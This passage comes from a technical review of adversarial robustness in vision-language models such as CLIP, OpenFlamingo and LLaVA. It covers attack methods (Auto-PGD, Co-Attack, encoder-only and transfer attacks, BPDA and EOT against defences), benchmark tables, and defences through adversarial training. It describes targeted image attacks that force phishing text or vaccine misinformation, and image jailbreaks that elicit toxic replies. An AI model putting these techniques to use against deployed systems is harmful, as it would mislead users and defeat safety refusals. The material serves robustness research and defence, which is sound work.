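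Schlarmann and Hein ran both kinds of attack on OpenFlamingo, an open model that connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model. They scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures how many word sequences a caption shares with human captions of the same picture and gives more weight to distinctive sequences. The lowest possible score is 0, and good models can exceed 100. Human captions randomly assigned to the wrong pictures score about 3.

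On 100 photographs, with a budget of only 1/255, the number of Auto-PGD steps made a large difference:

| Steps | CIDEr after untargeted attack | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

A tester who stopped after ten steps would have concluded that an attacker can't dictate the model's captions. Neither column had levelled off by 5,000 steps, so the true worst case is probably worse than these results show.

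For the main tests, Schlarmann and Hein had enough compute to run 500 attack steps on 1,000 examples from each dataset. On COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, untargeted attacks lowered the CIDEr score from 84.0 to 9.6 at 1/255 and to 1.7 at 4/255, which is below the score for randomly assigned captions. The targeted attack made the model write "Please reset your password" for 51.7% of images at 1/255 and for all of them at 4/255. A longer false caption about vaccination succeeded for 4.0% of images at 1/255 and 83.8% at 4/255. A targeted success rate depends on the chosen text as well as the model, so the 4.0% is weak evidence of how well the model would resist a shorter caption.

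In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) developed this method into a stronger pipeline that needs less compute. They first run 100 steps of Auto-PGD against each of several reference answers, using 16-bit numbers to save time. They stop attacking an image once its score falls below a threshold. They then attack the remaining images again with 32-bit numbers, which is slower but finds more failures because rounding distorts the gradients less. For question answering, they add attacks that push the model towards a specific wrong answer.

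Under this pipeline, LLaVA's COCO score falls from 115.5 to 4.0 at 2/255 and 3.1 at 4/255. Its accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, falls from 74.5% to 2.9% at 2/255 and zero at 4/255. Variants of the approach are still in use, and Malik and colleagues report results under both Auto-PGD and a stronger ensemble.

Weaker tests are also still common. *SmoothShift* (2026) reports that the same undefended LLaVA model keeps COCO scores of 31.4 and 15.0 under Auto-PGD at 2/255 and 4/255. Its accuracy on VQAv2 at 4/255 is 30.3%, whereas the pipeline reduced it to zero. The two papers report similar scores without an attack (115.1 and 115.5 on COCO, 76.4% and 74.5% on VQAv2). Differences in the images or scoring may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the attack. If so, almost all of the 30.3% reflects the limits of the search, and a defended model's score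 under the same attack could be inflated too. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) uses an even smaller search, a single run of 50 PGD steps at 8/255.

### Searching text, alone and together with images

PGD doesn't apply directly to words, so attackers usually choose replacements from a list. BERT-Attack, which many multimodal studies use, first ranks the words in a sentence by their influence on the model's output. It then takes plausible substitutes from a language model and keeps the one that does the most damage, for example by moving the sentence's embedding furthest. If several words may change, BERT-Attack chooses replacements one by one to save time, so it can miss a damaging combination of replacements that each do little damage alone.

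Adding a text attack to an image attack doesn't always lower accuracy further. Zhou and colleagues ran PGD on images and BERT-Attack on the captions that name CLIP's categories. On CIFAR-10, CLIP's accuracy was 9.3% under the image attack alone and 11.7% under both. Adding the text attack also raised accuracy slightly on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, and lowered it only on CIFAR-100, from 4.6% to 2.4%. The true worst-case accuracy under a joint attack on CIFAR-10 can't be above 9.3%, so the combined search missed attacks that the image search found.

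Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, explain how image and text attacks can interfere with each other. Each change shifts the model's embedding. If the image change shifts it by 3 units and the text change shifts it by 2 in the opposite direction, the combined shift is only 1, whereas it would be 5 if both pointed the same way. When they optimised image and text separately, the angle between the two shifts ranged from 0 to 180 degrees.

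Their coordinated attack, called Co-Attack, changes the text first, because discrete changes are harder to optimise, and then runs PGD on the image paired with the altered text. For models that merge both inputs into one embedding, the image's loss has two parts. One increases with distance from the embedding of the original image with the altered text, and the other, with three times the weight, increases with distance from the embedding of the original pair. The angles then fell mostly below 90 degrees. For CLIP, which has no merged embedding, the attack moves the image's embedding away from both its original position and the embedding of the altered caption.

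Zhang and colleagues tested Co-Attack on ALBEF and TCL, two models that merge image and text. The task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a picture. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2/255 and replace one token. PGD ran for ten steps.

| Attack | Success on ALBEF | Success on TCL |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 77.3% | 72.5% |
| Image and text, optimised separately | 70.6% | 66.5% |
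| Image and text, coordinated | 79.3% | 76.4% |

Coordinating the attacks fixed the interference, but the gain over the image attack alone was only 2 to 4 percentage points. The gain was much larger for CLIP on Flickr30K, in the task of matching a photograph to its caption, where success rates were 56.2% for the image attack alone, 64.0% for separate attacks and 73.8% for Co-Attack. But in one of the corresponding tests of ALBEF on COCO, separate attacks did slightly better than Co-Attack, with 60.5% against 58.8%. Co-Attack chooses the text without accounting for how the image will change, so it doesn't solve the joint maximisation exactly. *VLATTACK* (2023) instead alternates between the text and image searches.

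The choice of loss mattered more than coordination in some of these tests. When Zhang and colleagues attacked ALBEF's merged embedding instead of its final answer, the image-only attack succeeded 42.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% in the table.

Joint optimisation is simpler when both inputs are continuous. Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning*, ran PGD on sound and video together. On Kinetics-Sounds, a set of short clips, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.6% when they attacked the sound, 6.6% when they attacked the video and 5.0% when they attacked both. The video attack alone therefore reduced accuracy almost as much as the joint attack. On AudioSet, a larger collection, the joint attack lowered the model's average precision by 0.245, more than the sum of the reductions from attacking sound (0.117) and video (0.088) separately.

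### Attacking the vision encoder alone

Calculating gradients through an entire vision-language model takes a lot of compute, most of it in the language model. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, therefore attack only the vision encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models they tested. *PA-Attack* (2026), which appeared six months earlier, had already compared its own attack on vision encoders with several older ones.

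For a targeted attack, Zini and colleagues alter an image until its embedding is close to that of a chosen target image. For an untargeted attack, they push the embedding as far as possible from where it started. This distance and its gradient are both zero at the original image, so they add a little random noise to start the search. Each attack runs for 50 steps. The full model then describes the altered image in one sentence, and another language model judges whether the description matches the target image or, for an untargeted attack, differs from the original description.

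The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each paired at random with an unrelated target, and results were averaged over four runs. The smallest budget was 0.05 of the brightness range (about 13/255) and the largest was 0.20 (51/255).

| Model | Targeted, 13/255 | Targeted, 51/255 | Untargeted, 13/255 | Untargeted, 51/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
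| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% | 97.1% |

Even the smallest budget is more than three times the 4/255 that Schlarmann and Hein used, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. The untargeted rates also depend on the judge, which may count a harmless change of emphasis as a different description. Its verdicts on pictures with random noise of the same size would show how often this happens.

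The 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision, which Zini and colleagues interpret as strong robustness, may instead reflect a weak attack. In the table, quadrupling the budget didn't raise the targeted success rate, although untargeted attacks disrupted the same model more than 90% of the time. The search may have stopped too early, as Schlarmann and Hein's did at ten steps. If the code follows the printed algorithm, which multiplies the step size by the raw gradient instead of its sign, small gradients could also have kept the changes to the images too small to use the larger budget.

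Attacking the encoder alone instead of the full model cut memory use from 44–47% to 13–16% of an 80 GB graphics processor. An encoder attack on Qwen2.5-VL took about 100 seconds, whereas an attack through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. In principle, the full-model attack can find everything the encoder attack finds and more, because it follows the loss on the actual answer. But when time is limited, the encoder attack may come closer to the worst case because its search is easier.

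### One perturbation against several models

An attacker who can't read the target's weights can build an image that fools several readable models at once, in the hope that it will also fool the target. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, an earlier version of their 2021 paper, express this as a min-max problem in which the attacker does the minimising:

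$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal X}\;\max_{i\in\{1,\dots,K\}}F_i(\delta)$$

𝒳 is the set of allowed changes, and F_i(δ) is the attacker's loss on model i, which is low when the change δ fools that model. The maximum is the loss on the model that is hardest to fool, and the attacker looks for a change that fools even that model.

Minimising the average loss can select a different change from the min-max rule. Suppose a model is fooled whenever its loss is below 0.7. One change gives losses of 0.1 and 0.9 on two models, and another gives 0.55 and 0.6. The first has the lower average, 0.5 against 0.575, but fools only one model. The min-max rule selects the second, which has the lower maximum loss and fools both.

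Wang and colleagues give each model a weight, then alternate between taking a PGD step on the image using the weighted losses and shifting weight towards the models that still resist the attack. A penalty keeps the weights from collapsing onto a single model, which would make the search unstable. They call the method APGD, but it is unrelated to Auto-PGD. On CIFAR-10, they report average improvements of 9% to 35% over ordinary PGD, depending on the task. They also prove that, under smoothness conditions, the method converges to a stationary point. No small adjustment at such a point improves the result to first order, but a better attack may exist elsewhere.

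### Models with closed weights

Attack images made on an open model are most likely to work on a closed product when that product uses a publicly available vision encoder. Zini and colleagues argue that images made on an open encoder would work against any system that uses it, but they leave transfer between different architectures to future research. A company that retrains its copy of the encoder may change which perturbations work.

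Published attacks have succeeded on closed models. Schlarmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which large perturbations fooled Google's Bard, and the 2024 overview *Seeing is Deceiving* describes an attack that was developed for driving scenes but also deceived GPT-4V. These cases prove that vulnerable inputs exist, but not how common they are.

Experiments that transfer attacks between open models show how much the success rate depends on the attack. *Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision-Language Pre-training Models through Collaborative Multimodal Interaction* (2024) attributes the large gap between transferred and white-box attacks partly to methods that neglect how image and text interact. Its attack, generated on ALBEF, raised success rates on TCL and two versions of CLIP by 8% to 17% over earlier methods. The target models were the same, so the earlier, lower rates had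 overstated their robustness.

If a transferred image fails, the closed model may be robust, or it may just be sensitive to different changes. The service may also resize or compress uploads, which can destroy a perturbation not built to survive those steps. An attacker with enough queries could adapt the image, and someone who obtained the weights could run PGD directly. Accuracy under transferred attacks is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, but usually a looser one than a thorough white-box test gives.

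## Training experiments: adjusting the model's weights against attacks

When a defender can retrain the model, every setting of the weights is a candidate defence with its own worst attack, so the choice isn't limited to a short list. Adversarial training searches these candidates by making many small adjustments to the weights.

### One training step

Malik and colleagues apply adversarial training to LLaVA as a whole. Each training step has five parts:

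1. Take a batch of images with their prompts and correct answers.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image to raise the loss on the correct answer. (The LLaVA experiments use three PGD steps and a budget of 4/255.)
3. Compute the model's loss on the attacked images.
4. Hold the attacked images fixed, compute how the loss responds to each weight, and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.
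5. Discard the attacked images and repeat with the next batch and the new weights.

In symbols, for a batch of n examples,

$$\hat\delta_i=\mathrm{PGD}(\theta_k;\,x_i,t_i,y_i),\qquad \theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta L(\theta_k;\,x_i+\hat\delta_i,\,t_i,\,y_i)$$

where θ_k are the current weights, δ̂_i is the change PGD found for image i, and η sets the size of the weight update. Danskin's theorem is the usual justification for the fourth part, with the gaps described earlier.

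The attacks must be new each time because the most harmful change depends on the weights. In the linear model from the first section, the second image value had a weight of −0.3, so the attacker raised it by 0.1 and lowered the score by 0.03. If training moves that weight to +0.1, the same change raises the score by 0.01, and the attacker has to lower the value instead. Further training on the old image would prepare the model for an attack that no longer lowers the score.

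Large models show the same effect. Malik and colleagues built attack images against a LLaVA model with an ordinary CLIP encoder, using a perturbation limit of 8/255. The images reduced the model's CIDEr captioning score on COCO to 2.0. A second LLaVA model, with an adversarially trained encoder, scored 114.1 on the same images but 19.1 on images built against its own weights.

Training changes the model at every update and needs new attacks each time, so each attack must be fast, whereas researchers testing a finished defence can spend hours attacking it. Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen (2024), in *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships*, trained CLIP for 5,000 updates with 128 image-caption pairs per update, which required 640,000 attacks. Each PGD step takes about as long as an ordinary training update. They measured 1.13 seconds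 per update without attacks and 10.29 seconds with ten-step PGD. Attacks used in training therefore run for two to ten steps, compared with hundreds in a serious test.

### TeCoA and FARE

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) adapted the loop to CLIP in *Understanding Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. Their method, TeCoA, solves

$$\min_{\theta_I}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}-\log\frac{\exp\big(s(x+\delta,t_y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(s(x+\delta,t_j)/\tau\big)}\right]$$

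where s is the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and a caption's, t_y is the caption of the correct category, the t_j are the captions of all categories, and τ is a scaling constant. With two categories and scaled similarities of 3 for the correct caption and 1 for the wrong one, the loss is 0.13. An attack that reverses the two similarities raises it to 2.13.

TeCoA changes only the image encoder's weights, θ_I, and keeps the text encoder and captions fixed. The loss depends only on how close the image embedding is to each caption relative to the others, so the embedding can move far from its original position as long as the correct caption remains the closest. This suits classification but may cause problems for a language model trained on the original encoder's output.

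Schlarmann and colleagues proposed FARE in *Robust CLIP* to avoid this problem. Its objective is

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2\right]$$

where φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ is a frozen copy of the original CLIP encoder. The attacker pushes the embedding of the altered image away from the position that the original encoder gave the unaltered one, and the defender pulls it back. FARE needs no labels or captions. Because "no change" is also an allowed change, the loss limits how far the embeddings of ordinary images move, so the new encoder can replace the old one in an existing LLaVA without retraining the language model.

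The two inner problems define damage differently, and neither includes the attacker's actual goal against LLaVA, which is to make it write a wrong answer.

### Robustly pretrained encoders in LLaVA

Malik and colleagues argue that keeping an encoder close to the original CLIP limits how robust it can become. They test encoders without this constraint in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses the language model Vicuna-7B. They run the standard LLaVA training separately for each encoder, first training the projection layer on image-caption pairs, then training the projection layer and the language model to follow instructions.

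The strongest candidates come from AdvXL, a family of encoders introduced in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). These encoders had CLIP-style adversarial training on image-caption pairs from the web, then adversarial training as classifiers on ImageNet. The AdvXLCLIP variants skip the ImageNet stage. ViT-B/16, a smaller classifier with adversarial training on ImageNet alone, serves as a comparison.

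Training a LLaVA around every encoder is expensive, so they first screened the candidates with a quick test. They fitted a linear map W from the robust encoder's output φ_r to CLIP's output φ_c by minimising

$$1-\cos\big(\phi_c(x),\,W\phi_r(x)\big)$$

and then used CLIP's captions to classify images under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255. The AdvXL encoders kept much of CLIP's ability to recognise new categories, and the encoders with ImageNet training alone did not. The screening predicted which encoders would work well in LLaVA.

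The main tests used 500 images from each of six datasets. The weaker attack ran 100 steps of Auto-PGD against a single reference answer. The stronger one was an ensemble of the kind Schlarmann and colleagues developed. Each cell below gives the average CIDEr score on two captioning datasets, followed by the average percentage accuracy on four question-answering datasets.

| Encoder | No attack | Auto-PGD, 4/255 | Auto-PGD, 8/255 | Ensemble, 8/255 |
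|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 / 54.5 | 9.6 / 14.0 | 5.1 / 12.5 | 1.1 / 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 / 48.5 | 55.0 / 30.9 | 39.0 / 25.9 | 13.0 / 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP (also kept close to CLIP) | 85.6 / 46.4 | 49.4 / 28.0 | 30.3 / 21.8 | 11.2 / 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 / 36.6 | 36.6 / 26.1 | 20.3 / 19.1 | 7.3 / 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 / 45.8 | 73.6 / 35.2 | 56.2 / 27.6 | 34.4 / 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 / 51.9 | 81.5 / 43.0 | 64.1 / 32.5 | 41.6 / 25.9 |

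AdvXLCLIP-L has the same size and architecture as the ordinary CLIP encoder. Under the ensemble it beats FARE by 28.5 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points, and it also loses less without an attack. But on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, FARE scored slightly higher under the ensemble, with 23.9% to AdvXLCLIP-L's 23.0%.

In the two attack columns at 8/255, accuracy depends heavily on the attack used. The undefended model scores 12.5% under Auto-PGD but zero under the ensemble. On OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, FARE and Sim-CLIP both score 23% under Auto-PGD, the weaker attack. Under the ensemble, FARE falls to 8% and Sim-CLIP to 13%.

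Malik and colleagues attribute the gain to adversarial pretraining on images and text together, and to not constraining the model to stay close to CLIP. Their experiments don't separate the effects of these two factors from the effect of the amount of training data. FARE and Sim-CLIP were adversarially trained on ImageNet, which is far smaller than the web-scale datasets used to train AdvXLCLIP. The image-only model in the comparison, ViT-B/16, is also small and was trained on a small dataset, so we can't infer from its poor result what image-only adversarial training could achieve at a larger scale.

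LLaVA lost most of its robustness when it used ordinary CLIP alongside AdvXL-G, because an attacker needs only one weak encoder to mislead the language model. Under Auto-PGD at 4/255, LLaVA kept a COCO score of 93.2 with AdvXL-G alone but only 18.1 with both encoders, barely above the 12.3 with CLIP alone.

### Adversarial training of the language model

Replacing the encoder does not expose LLaVA to attacks during its own training. Malik and colleagues next ran the five-part loop during the instruction stage, using PGD with gradients computed through the whole system. They kept the vision encoder frozen and adjusted the projection layer and a small set of weights added to the language model.

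With an ordinary CLIP encoder this failed. Without an attack, the average captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and question-answering accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under Auto-PGD at 8/255, captioning fell from 5.1 to 1.8 and question answering from 12.5% to 5.9%. Under the ensemble, no dataset score exceeded 1.3. This is likely because the frozen encoder's output changes so much under attack that it retains little of the original picture, so the language model learns to answer from unreliable input and gets worse at using good input. Malik and colleagues note that a concurrent project found the same failure.

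The loop helped a little when it started from AdvXLCLIP-L. Under the ensemble at 8/255, the captioning score rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.2%. Under Auto-PGD at 4/255, the budget used in training, the loop made almost no difference (81.5 to 81.2 for captions, and 43.0% both times for questions). The robust encoder therefore accounts for most of the final result. The captioning gain of 1.9 points was measured on 1,000 images and could be partly due to chance.

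This training also lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Question-answering accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4%. Malik and colleagues report that the captioning average fell from 96.1 to 92.1, but their listed post-training scores for the two captioning datasets average 88.8, which would make the loss 7.3 points instead of 4.0.

Training the encoder's weights as well made the system less robust, lowering the captioning score under the ensemble from 43.5 to 35.1. In the outer minimisation, allowing more weights to change can't raise the lowest achievable worst-case loss on the training data, so either the training missed that minimum or its gains didn't carry over to the test images. Three PGD steps may have been too weak an attack, or the instruction data may have been too small to preserve what the encoder had learned from the web.

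A stronger training attack didn't help much either. Models trained with one PGD step scored 42.1 on captions and 27.3% on questions, compared with 43.5 and 30.2% for three steps and 42.7 and 29.8% for five. Extending adversarial training to the first LLaVA stage changed the results to 42.0 and 30.7%. Malik and colleagues judged this benefit too small for the extra computation.

### Budgets and attacks outside the training set-up

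All of LLaVA's adversarial training used a budget of 4/255, so the results at 8/255 test the model beyond its training budget. Under the ensemble, the loop raised the COCO score by 3.9 points at 2/255, 4.0 at 4/255 and 3.1 at 8/255. It raised VQAv2 accuracy by 2.6, 3.2 and 5.2 percentage points at the same budgets. The benefit persisted at 8/255, although the scores themselves fell steeply.

The training attacks were untargeted, so Malik and colleagues also tried to make the model write one of three chosen texts, such as a request to reset a password. They ran 10,000 steps of Auto-PGD on 25 images for each text. The attacks almost always succeeded against LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. With FARE, some succeeded at 4/255 and most at 8/255. They rarely succeeded against the two AdvXLCLIP-L versions at either budget. With only 75 attempts per model and budget, the test can't measure a low success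 rate precisely.

Another test used jailbreaks, attacks that try to make a model produce content it should refuse. The attacker paired an optimised image with about 1,200 prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, and a classifier counted how many replies were toxic.

| Model | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
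| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, LLaVA trained adversarially | 196 | 252 | 261 |

The adversarially trained model produced the fewest toxic replies at every budget, even though its training contained no jailbreaks. But the attack was not the strongest possible, because the number of toxic replies with CLIP fell from 573 to 503 when the budget grew. At 128/255, FARE did worse than no defence, so a defence that works at one budget may not work at a much larger one.

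Making a model robust to pixel attacks can also make it more vulnerable to other image changes. AdvXLCLIP-L's captioning score fell by 95% between the mildest and the most severe contrast change, compared with 31% for CLIP.

### Random noise added to the image

Retraining isn't always practical, so Malik and colleagues tried adding random noise to each image before it reached a non-robust LLaVA model. The attacker knew the model's weights but not that the user would add noise. The defence raised scores under the ensemble from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on ordinary images.

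The measurements suggest that noise works by disturbing the precise combination of small changes that PGD finds for one exact input. Noise moved the embeddings of attacked images much further than those of clean images, and it moved them back towards the original. As the noise increased, the average cosine similarity between the projected features of an attacked image and those of its clean version rose from 0.53 to 0.71. For the adversarially trained model, the similarity was already about 0.95, so noise could do little to increase it.

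The comparison with robust models is uneven because their attacker knew everything about them, while the noisy model's attacker didn't know about the noise, its only defence. Malik and colleagues therefore also tested an attacker who expected noise and averaged the loss over several noisy copies of the image. The defence still helped, but they concede that the benefit doesn't extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker.

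Changing the text prompt worked less well. An earlier study had reported that warning the model about a possible attack, or putting random text before the question, improved robustness under single-answer Auto-PGD. Malik and colleagues repeated the test on a non-robust LLaVA with the ensemble and found only marginal gains.

### Training against image and text together

The training methods so far assume that the attacker changes only the image. Zhou and colleagues, whose joint attacks on CLIP appeared in the previous section, proposed MMCoA, which trains both encoders. It pulls the embeddings of attacked images towards those of the original captions, and the embeddings of attacked captions towards those of the original images. The defender therefore minimises the worst case for each modality separately, but this doesn't cover the joint worst case, as the linear model in the first section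 showed.

Waseda and colleagues put both changes inside one maximum. Their method, multimodal adversarial training (MAT), aims to solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\left[\max_{\delta_I\in\Delta_I,\;\delta_T\in\Delta_T}L(\theta;\,x+\delta_I,\,t+\delta_T)\right]$$

where Δ_I allows image changes of up to 2/255 and Δ_T allows the replacement of one token. Solving the joint problem at every update would take too long, so they approximate it in sequence. BERT-Attack first picks the replacement that most lowers the similarity between the caption and the unaltered image. Two steps of PGD then change the image to lower its similarity to the altered caption. The model trains on the resulting pair with CLIP's usual contrastive loss, which also compares each image with the other captions in the batch.

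The attack and the weight update thus use different losses. Waseda and colleagues tried using the full contrastive loss for the attack, but each update then took 461 seconds instead of 8.8. At that rate, 5,000 updates would take almost 27 days instead of about 12 hours.

The table below shows the percentage of Flickr30k images for which CLIP ranks a correct caption first. SGA is a joint attack that extends Co-Attack by using several captions and images together. For the TeCoA row, Waseda and colleagues adapted the method to this task and allowed training to change all the weights.

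| Training | No attack | Image (PGD) | Text (BERT-Attack) | Joint (Co-Attack) | Joint (SGA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.1 | 11.9 | 75.4 | 11.0 | 0.6 |
| FARE | 75.9 | 69.7 | 53.2 | 41.8 | 27.1 |
| TeCoA, adapted | 83.1 | 77.7 | 64.7 | 52.9 | 27.5 |
| MAT | 83.7 | 77.4 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 37.5 |

MAT and the adapted TeCoA score about the same under an image attack alone, but their scores differ by ten percentage points under SGA. MAT lowers accuracy without an attack by 8.4 points. Under the text attack, it does slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, largely because its accuracy was already lower without an attack.

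MAT's advantage under SGA also appeared for other models. On COCO, ALBEF scored 31.2% on the same measure with MAT and 14.2% with the adapted TeCoA, while BLIP scored 31.3% and 20.2%. MAT had no advantage when the attacker had no text to change. In captioning, where the only input is an image, BLIP's CIDEr score under attack was 74.4 with MAT and 77.8 with FARE.

The objective of the image attack mattered far more than the other parts of the approximation that were varied. Changing the image before the text gave 36.3% instead of 37.5%, and a third pass over the text gave 38.1% with 59% more computation. Ten PGD steps instead of two gave 38.5% but nearly doubled the computation and reduced clean accuracy to 79.9%. When PGD pushed the image's embedding away from its original position instead of away from the caption, the trained model scored only 16.2% under SGA.

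Adding varied data helped more than making the attack more thorough. The basic experiments use one of Flickr30k's five captions for each image. Training on all five raised accuracy under SGA to 45.6% and clean accuracy to 85.7%. Waseda and colleagues explain that an image has many correct descriptions, so a single caption poorly represents the image-caption pairs the model will be given.

### Vulnerability-aware training

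To avoid setting budgets in different units, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, let the attacker change the encoded features of each modality instead of the inputs. The budget for a modality is a fraction λ of the size of its features. If x_m are the features of modality m, w_m is its share of the total budget and the shares add up to 1, a single-step attack raises the loss by roughly

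$$\Delta L\approx\lambda\sum_{m}w_m\,\|x_m\|\,\|\nabla_{x_m}L\|$$

The product of feature size and gradient size measures how vulnerable a modality is. If the product is 3 for video and 1 for sound, splitting the budget equally raises the loss by 2λ. Dividing it in proportion to vulnerability raises the loss by 2.5λ, and putting it all on video raises the loss by 3λ.

This suggests training on attacks that concentrate on the weakest modality, but the results were poor. With FGSM-RS, a fast training method that uses a one-step attack, ordinary adversarial training kept 55.8% accuracy under PGD, and training on the concentrated attack kept 35.5%. Zhang and colleagues believe that budgets that shift between rounds of training make it unstable. Their method, VARMAT, leaves the budgets equal and adds a penalty to the training loss:

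$$\beta\sum_m\|\nabla_{x_m}L\|$$

The penalty flattens the loss around each input, most strongly for the modalities where it is steepest, and adds little to the training time.

The VARMAT experiments used HighMMT, a model that handles many modalities, and four fast training methods. Gains in accuracy under attack varied across several methods and attacks. On CMU-MOSEI, where the task is to judge sentiment from video, text and sound, they ranged from 0.4 to 12.7 percentage points, with the largest raising accuracy from 55.8% to 68.5%. The largest gains on two other datasets were 22.2 points for recognising humour (35.8% to 58.0%) and 11.2 points for recognising digits from images and sound (1.6% to 12.7%). Clean accuracy changed by less than two points in most cases, but fell from 67.7% to 62.2% in one of the digit experiments.

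The models were trained at λ = 0.01 and tested against attacks at 0.2 and 0.5, so the gains extend to much larger budgets. However, an attacker usually controls a video file, not the features inside the model. A bound on feature changes implies protection against input changes only if we know how far an allowed input change can move the features, which the experiments don't establish.

### Why a low training loss isn't a guarantee

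Training lowers the loss on the changes its attack finds, but the loss on the worst allowed changes can stay high. Suppose an attacker may change one colour value by anything from −4 to 4, and the training attack takes a single step of full size, so it tries only −4 and 4. The weights can adjust until the loss is low at both ends but still high at 2. The training loss is then low, although the model fails on a smaller change than the ones it trained on. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, can appear suddenly with one-step attacks. The fast methods that Zhang and colleagues build on include measures to prevent it.

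A variant of VARMAT shows how the choice of threat model can give a misleading result. It penalised the product of feature size and gradient size, which the model can reduce by shrinking its features. When trained with FGSM-RS, this variant kept 75.8% accuracy under a PGD attack on features at λ = 0.5, almost as high as its accuracy without an attack. When Zhang and colleagues ran PGD on the inputs instead, at λ = 0.1, accuracy fell to 7.2%. The recommended version of VARMAT also fell, from 68.5% to 9.6%, with the same training method, although it kept 39% to 54% with the other three. Some of these input changes may have gone beyond values that real data can take, so the figures may overstate the weakness. They still show that a model can score high against feature changes and very low against input changes.

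Even with an exact inner maximisation, a model can withstand the worst attack on every training image and still fail on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that closing this gap takes more examples than achieving ordinary accuracy. This may partly explain why encoders with web-scale adversarial training did much better in LLaVA than those trained on ImageNet.

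## Repeat tests with attacks designed for the defence

In the min-max formula, the attacker searches for the worst input after the defender has fixed the defence. A tester who adds a defence to a model therefore has to run the inner maximisation again, through the model and the defence together. Many testers instead build attack images against the undefended model, pass them through the defence and count the correct answers. This still gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy, but the bound can be very loose, as it was when the robust LLaVA model was tested on images built against an ordinary one.

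An adaptive attack is designed or re-optimised against a particular defence. Designing one takes work because a defence can make the attacker's search fail without removing the harmful inputs.

### How JPEG compression hides the gradient

Some defenders compress every image with JPEG before passing it to the model, hoping to discard an attacker's small changes. JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by the strengths of 64 wave patterns. It divides each strength by a fixed number and rounds the result to a whole number. Because of this rounding, almost any tiny change to the input leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is zero and PGD stays at its starting point.

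Suppose JPEG rounds one of these strengths to the nearest multiple of 10, and the model fails whenever the rounded value is 30 or more. The attacker may change the strength by up to 4. JPEG rounds a strength of 23 to 20, and does the same to nearby values, so PGD finds no direction to move in and the tester records a success for the defence. But the attacker can raise the strength to 26, which rounds to 30, so the model still has a weakness that PGD failed to find.

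The standard remedy is to run the real compression on the forward pass and replace it with something smooth on the backward pass, when computing the gradient. A compressed picture looks much like the original, so the attacker can pretend that JPEG returns its input unchanged. With g for the compression,

$$\nabla_x L(\theta;\,g(x),y)\;\approx\;\nabla_z L(\theta;\,z,y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

In the example, if the loss rises with the value the model receives, the approximate gradient is positive, so the attacker raises the strength. The attack climbs from 23 in steps of 1 and succeeds by 26. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a defence changes its input too much to be treated as leaving it unchanged, the attacker can substitute a smooth function that imitates the defence more closely.

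Randomness obstructs the search in another way. If the defender picks the JPEG quality at random for each image, a gradient computed for one setting may mislead the attacker about the others. The attacker therefore averages over K random draws r₁, …, r_K:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(\theta;\,g_r(x),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(\theta;\,g_{r_k}(x),y)$$

If three equally likely settings give a pixel gradients of +3, +1 and −1, the average is +1, so the attacker should raise the pixel's value even though one gradient is negative. Averaging gradients over K sampled settings is called expectation over transformation (EOT), and it multiplies the computation for each step by K. Against random JPEG the attacker needs both techniques. Some protection may remain even then, because the attacker still can't see which setting the defender will draw.

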